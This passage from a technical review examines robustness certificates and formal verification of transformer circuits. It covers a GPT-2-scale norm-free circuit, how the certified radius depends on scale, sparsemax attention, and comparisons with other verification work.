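At h = 1 the neurons' outputs are 1 and −0.1, so the margin is 1 + 1 + 0.4 = 2.4. If the perturbation enters after the neurons, the margin is affine in their outputs, with coefficients 1 and −4, and the exact radius is 2.4/5 = 0.48. If it enters at h, the margin has three pieces:

| Range of h | Margin |
|---|---|
| h < 0 | 1.8 − 0.3h |
| 0 ≤ h < 2 | 1.8 + 0.6h |
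| h ≥ 2 | 9 − 3h |

From h = 1, the nearest branch boundaries are h = 0 and h = 2, both at distance 1. The real tie is at h = 3, at distance 2, while the traced formula ties at h = −3, at distance 4. The branch certificate therefore proves a radius of 1, although the true radius is 2. Using the traced formula alone would give an incorrect radius of 4.

The late certificate carries over to some extent. A LeakyReLU's output never changes by more than its input, so moving h by less than 0.48 moves each output by less than 0.48, which the late certificate already covers. The same argument works in a deeper network if we multiply bounds on how much each layer can amplify a change, but that product usually grows too fast for the result to be useful. Otherwise one has to cross the boundaries, for example with region search or branch-and-bound.

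Sparsemax attention adds more boundaries. Like BandNorm's projection, sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero. With two positions whose scores are 1.05 and 0, the weights are 1 and 0. If the first score falls to 0.95, the weights become 0.975 and 0.025, so the head also reads from the second position. Each set of attended positions has its own formula for the weights, and n positions allow up to 2ⁿ − 1 sets. Liao and colleagues encoded the choice of set exactly, using binary variables to sort the scores and mark which ones stay above the threshold.

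Products are a further obstacle because they remain even while the attended set is fixed. Each score is a sum of products of query and key entries. If a perturbation η changes a query entry to 1 + η and the matching key entry to 1 − η, their product is 1 − η², which is not affine. The head then multiplies the weights by the values, which also depend on η, so its output is in general a cubic polynomial in the perturbation.

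Liao and colleagues kept the products exact by using quadratic constraints. For a one-layer transformer that reads ten time steps, with only the last step free to change, the encoding had roughly 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables. Some inputs took more than an hour.

Faster methods bound each product by planes. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, then (x + 1)(1 − y) is never negative, which gives xy ≤ x − y + 1. Swapping x and y gives a second plane, xy ≤ y − x + 1. At x = y = 0 both planes allow a product of 1, but the real product is 0. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* uses both planes by writing the lower of the two as an expression with a ReLU, so that existing ReLU relaxations apply. This tightens the bounds, but the method remains incomplete.

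Somani handles the products in the GPT-2-scale circuit with a symbolic program. The program uses only token identities and positions, which perturbing a vector cannot change, so the head is linear for a fixed prompt. The only nonlinearities that a perturbation of the circuit's embeddings would pass through are the LeakyReLUs of a single MLP, so the circuit looks like a good candidate for a stronger certificate. But Somani's robustness results cover only the final residual.

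### What the property covers

With two candidate tokens, the exact radius is the score margin divided by a constant, so the radii and the margins rank the prompts identically. A reviewer could reasonably say that this theorem adds little.

The certificate's thinness makes it exact and quick to compute. The theorem also holds regardless of what caused the perturbation. If rounding, a component left out of the circuit or a small edit to the weights moves every coordinate of the residual by less than ρ, the decision doesn't change.

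The norm-free certificate gives no protection against changed text. Replacing one word produces a different residual, possibly far from the first. For edits that should change the answer, the certified radii even give a minimum distance between the two residuals. Suppose one prompt in the list needs a single quotation mark and another needs a double one. The single mark wins everywhere within the first residual's certified radius, and the double mark wins everywhere within the second's. These two regions can't overlap, so the residuals must differ in some coordinate by at least the sum of the two radii. The smallest radius is 0.01515, so the difference is at least 0.0303, three times the tested ε.

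Some certificates are closer to text. *Precise Verification of Transformers* puts the ball around word embeddings, motivated by attacks that replace words with synonyms. If a synonym's embedding lies inside the certified ball, substituting it can't change the classification. This is still indirect, since almost all vectors in the ball represent no word and a given synonym may well lie outside it.

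A more direct reply for a norm-free circuit is to add the edited prompts to the domain. Suppose a prompt has three replaceable words with ten synonyms each. That makes 11³ = 1,331 versions, which the verifier could check in 53 seconds at about 40 milliseconds per prompt. But this quickly becomes impractical, because ten replaceable words make about 26 billion versions, which would take 33 years to check.

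### What ε is measured against

Suppose we multiply everything a norm-free network writes into the residual by s, meaning the embeddings and the outputs of all attention layers and MLPs. We then divide by s the weights of every map that reads from the residual, including the unembedding. The two changes cancel, so the network computes the same scores for every input. But the coefficient vector w in the margin is s times smaller while the margin is the same, so the certified radius is s times larger.

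In the example from the previous section, w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and the margin is 0.25, which gives a radius of 0.25. With s = 4, w becomes (0.125, −0.075, 0.05) and the radius becomes 1. In the GPT-2-scale circuit, s = 10 would raise the smallest radius to 0.15, and s = 0.6 would lower it to 0.009. Nobody using the network could notice either rescaling, but the second would change the verdict at ε = 0.01 from "verified" to a counterexample.

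The same ε is therefore not an equally hard test for two models. Somani compared the BandNorm retrain with the norm-free retrain at the same four radii, without adjusting for scale. If the norm-free network's residual were typically five times larger, testing it at 0.01 would be as mild as testing the BandNorm network at 0.002. A difference in that direction is plausible, because training can lower the loss by lengthening the final residual when no normalization layer follows it. Scale can't account for everything, though, because an input exactly on a BandNorm boundary stays there at any scale.

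The problem doesn't arise when both networks receive the perturbation in the same units. Liao and colleagues perturbed the same driving measurements for small sparsemax transformers and MLPs of similar size that predict when a car will leave its lane. At a radius of 0.01, the MLPs were robust in all 100 test cases and the transformers in 69, although the transformers were generally more accurate.

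For an internal vector, the simplest repair is to report the radius relative to the spread of the residual. The smallest, median and largest radii of the GPT-2-scale circuit are 5.0%, 7.5% and 12.0% of the frozen standard deviation near the output of Somani's norm-free network, which is about 0.303. In the early layers the frozen standard deviation is about 0.031, so an ε of 0.01 would be about a third of it and a far harsher test than near the output. It would be better to divide each radius by the standard deviation of the circuit's own residual on that prompt, because the frozen constants describe the whole network. s also cancels out of that ratio.

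A reviewer could push further, since one can also scale each coordinate separately, or rotate the residual, and compensate in the maps that read it. Rotation alone can change an ℓ∞ radius in 768 dimensions by a factor of up to 27.7. A perturbation set that follows the data removes this freedom too (the construction is ours). Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the final residual over the prompts in D, and let K contain the perturbations η with ηᵀΣ⁻¹η ≤ ε². The margin can then fall by at most

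ε √(wᵀΣw).

wᵀΣw is the variance of w·r over the prompts, so its square root is the standard deviation of the gap between the two tokens' scores. The decision is safe if the margin is more than ε of these standard deviations. An invertible linear change to the residual does not affect this test, provided the reading maps compensate for it. However, the test depends only on the scores, so it gives no information about the internal vector beyond what the outputs show. A claim specifically about the residual requires defending a particular choice of coordinates and scale.

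### Which network the proof is about

Removing normalization creates a new model, and at GPT-2 scale the proof applies to a further modified version of that model. Somani first looked for sparse circuits already present in the norm-free model. In each of three rounds, Somani set the rules in advance and tested the circuits on held-out prompts, where the sparse circuits were repeatedly almost exact. For brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads, and in the final round the quotation circuit missed one prompt.

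Somani then built a circuit by installing the symbolic program, and took as the domain all 1,280 prompts from the final round, including the held-out ones. This left no unseen prompts for testing, and Somani makes no claim about unseen prompts. The solver also found a counterexample outside the domain, which Somani recorded. The claim is therefore limited to these 1,280 prompts, and a user can't treat them as a sample of all quotations.

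The rest of a network may bypass a circuit built into it. This happened in Somani's small network, where ordinary retraining restored the behaviour through routes that avoided the program. At GPT-2 scale, Somani froze every parameter outside the program head and trained only that head's value and output matrices. Those matrices contribute nothing when the program is switched off, so the training can't have created a new route around it. A route that already existed may remain, and Somani measures that separately. The certificate covers the circuit with all other connections set to zero, so it doesn't establish that the full network closes quotations the same way.

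Robustness alone can be certified without a circuit. The perturbation enters after every attention layer and MLP, so the full norm-free network also has an exact radius, equal to its own margin divided by ‖w‖₁. Running the network once on the prompt gives the margin. Comparing the top token with all 50,256 others, instead of comparing only the two quotation marks, takes about 39 million multiplications per prompt, which is very little, and would also cover cases where the network prefers some other token. The circuit is still necessary for the other three properties, which concern how the network does the task.

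Other researchers have proved properties of small transformers as trained, without installing a program. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have softmax attention but no MLPs or normalization layers. The researchers proved lower bounds on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

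Running a network on every input gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by working out that the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. One can then check only sequences with at most three different numbers and assume the worst about their order. That takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and proves an accuracy of 95.3%. A proof with about 2²¹ operations guarantees only 70.2%. The shorter proofs guarantee less accuracy because they assume the worst about the parts of the network that nobody has explained, and those worst cases compound.

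| Work | Network | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somani, GPT-2 scale | three-edge circuit with an installed program | 1,280 listed prompts, with a ball at the final residual | exact radius |
| Gross and colleagues | 151 one-layer transformers as trained | every possible input | lower bound on accuracy |
| *Precise Verification of Transformers* | ten softmax classifiers, up to the size of TinyBERT, a small language model | balls around the words of chosen sentences | lower bound on the margin, with possible false alarms |

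The last of these, from 2026, ran 1,400 verification tasks. None of the three results implies another, because they concern different properties of different networks. Somani's network is the largest, but the perturbation there passes through the least computation.

### How strong the comparison is

The evidence that removal works better than BandNorm comes from one author. It consists of two BandNorm runs and one norm-free run on the small network, and one run per variant at GPT-2 scale. Branch-unstable verdicts are absent for every seed, but the margins and the increase in loss depend on the run.

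On WikiText-103 the norm-free network had a perplexity of 52.51, slightly better than the baseline's 52.98, although its loss on OpenWebText was worse. Somani notes that the extra 5,000 training steps may explain part of the improvement. The lower perplexity is therefore not good evidence that removing normalization helps.

The comparison also mixes the effect of the network with that of the verifier, since only the norm-free retrain had an exact check. We therefore can't conclude from the two verdicts which network is more robust. Running a check that merges equivalent branches, or a region search, on the 64 undecided inputs per task would separate the two effects. If those inputs all passed, the remaining arguments for removing normalization would be the lower loss and the smaller solver encoding.

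As of early October 2026, the July revision seems to be the latest version of the paper, and it appears to have no independent replication or published critique. The harshest published assessment of the original approach is Somani's own. The May version described direct verification at GPT-2 scale as intractable and offered BandNorm for training verifiable circuits from scratch, but the July revision no longer recommended BandNorm for large models. Other groups have removed normalization from GPT-2 models, so that step has independent support, but the certificates do not.

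Checking them should not be hard. Somani has released the code, the protocols and the verification record for each input, along with a hash of the GPT-2-scale checkpoint so that others can confirm they have the same weights. Recomputing the 1,280 radii from those weights would test the verifier's code, but testing whether the method works on other networks requires new training runs. The small network has only about 8,000 parameters, so training ten new seeds of each design would take little compute. If all ten norm-free networks passed at ε = 0.01, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would be 69% to 100%, compared with 2.5% to 100% for a single success. Each run should also record the standard deviation of the final residual, because the radii of the two designs can't be compared without it.
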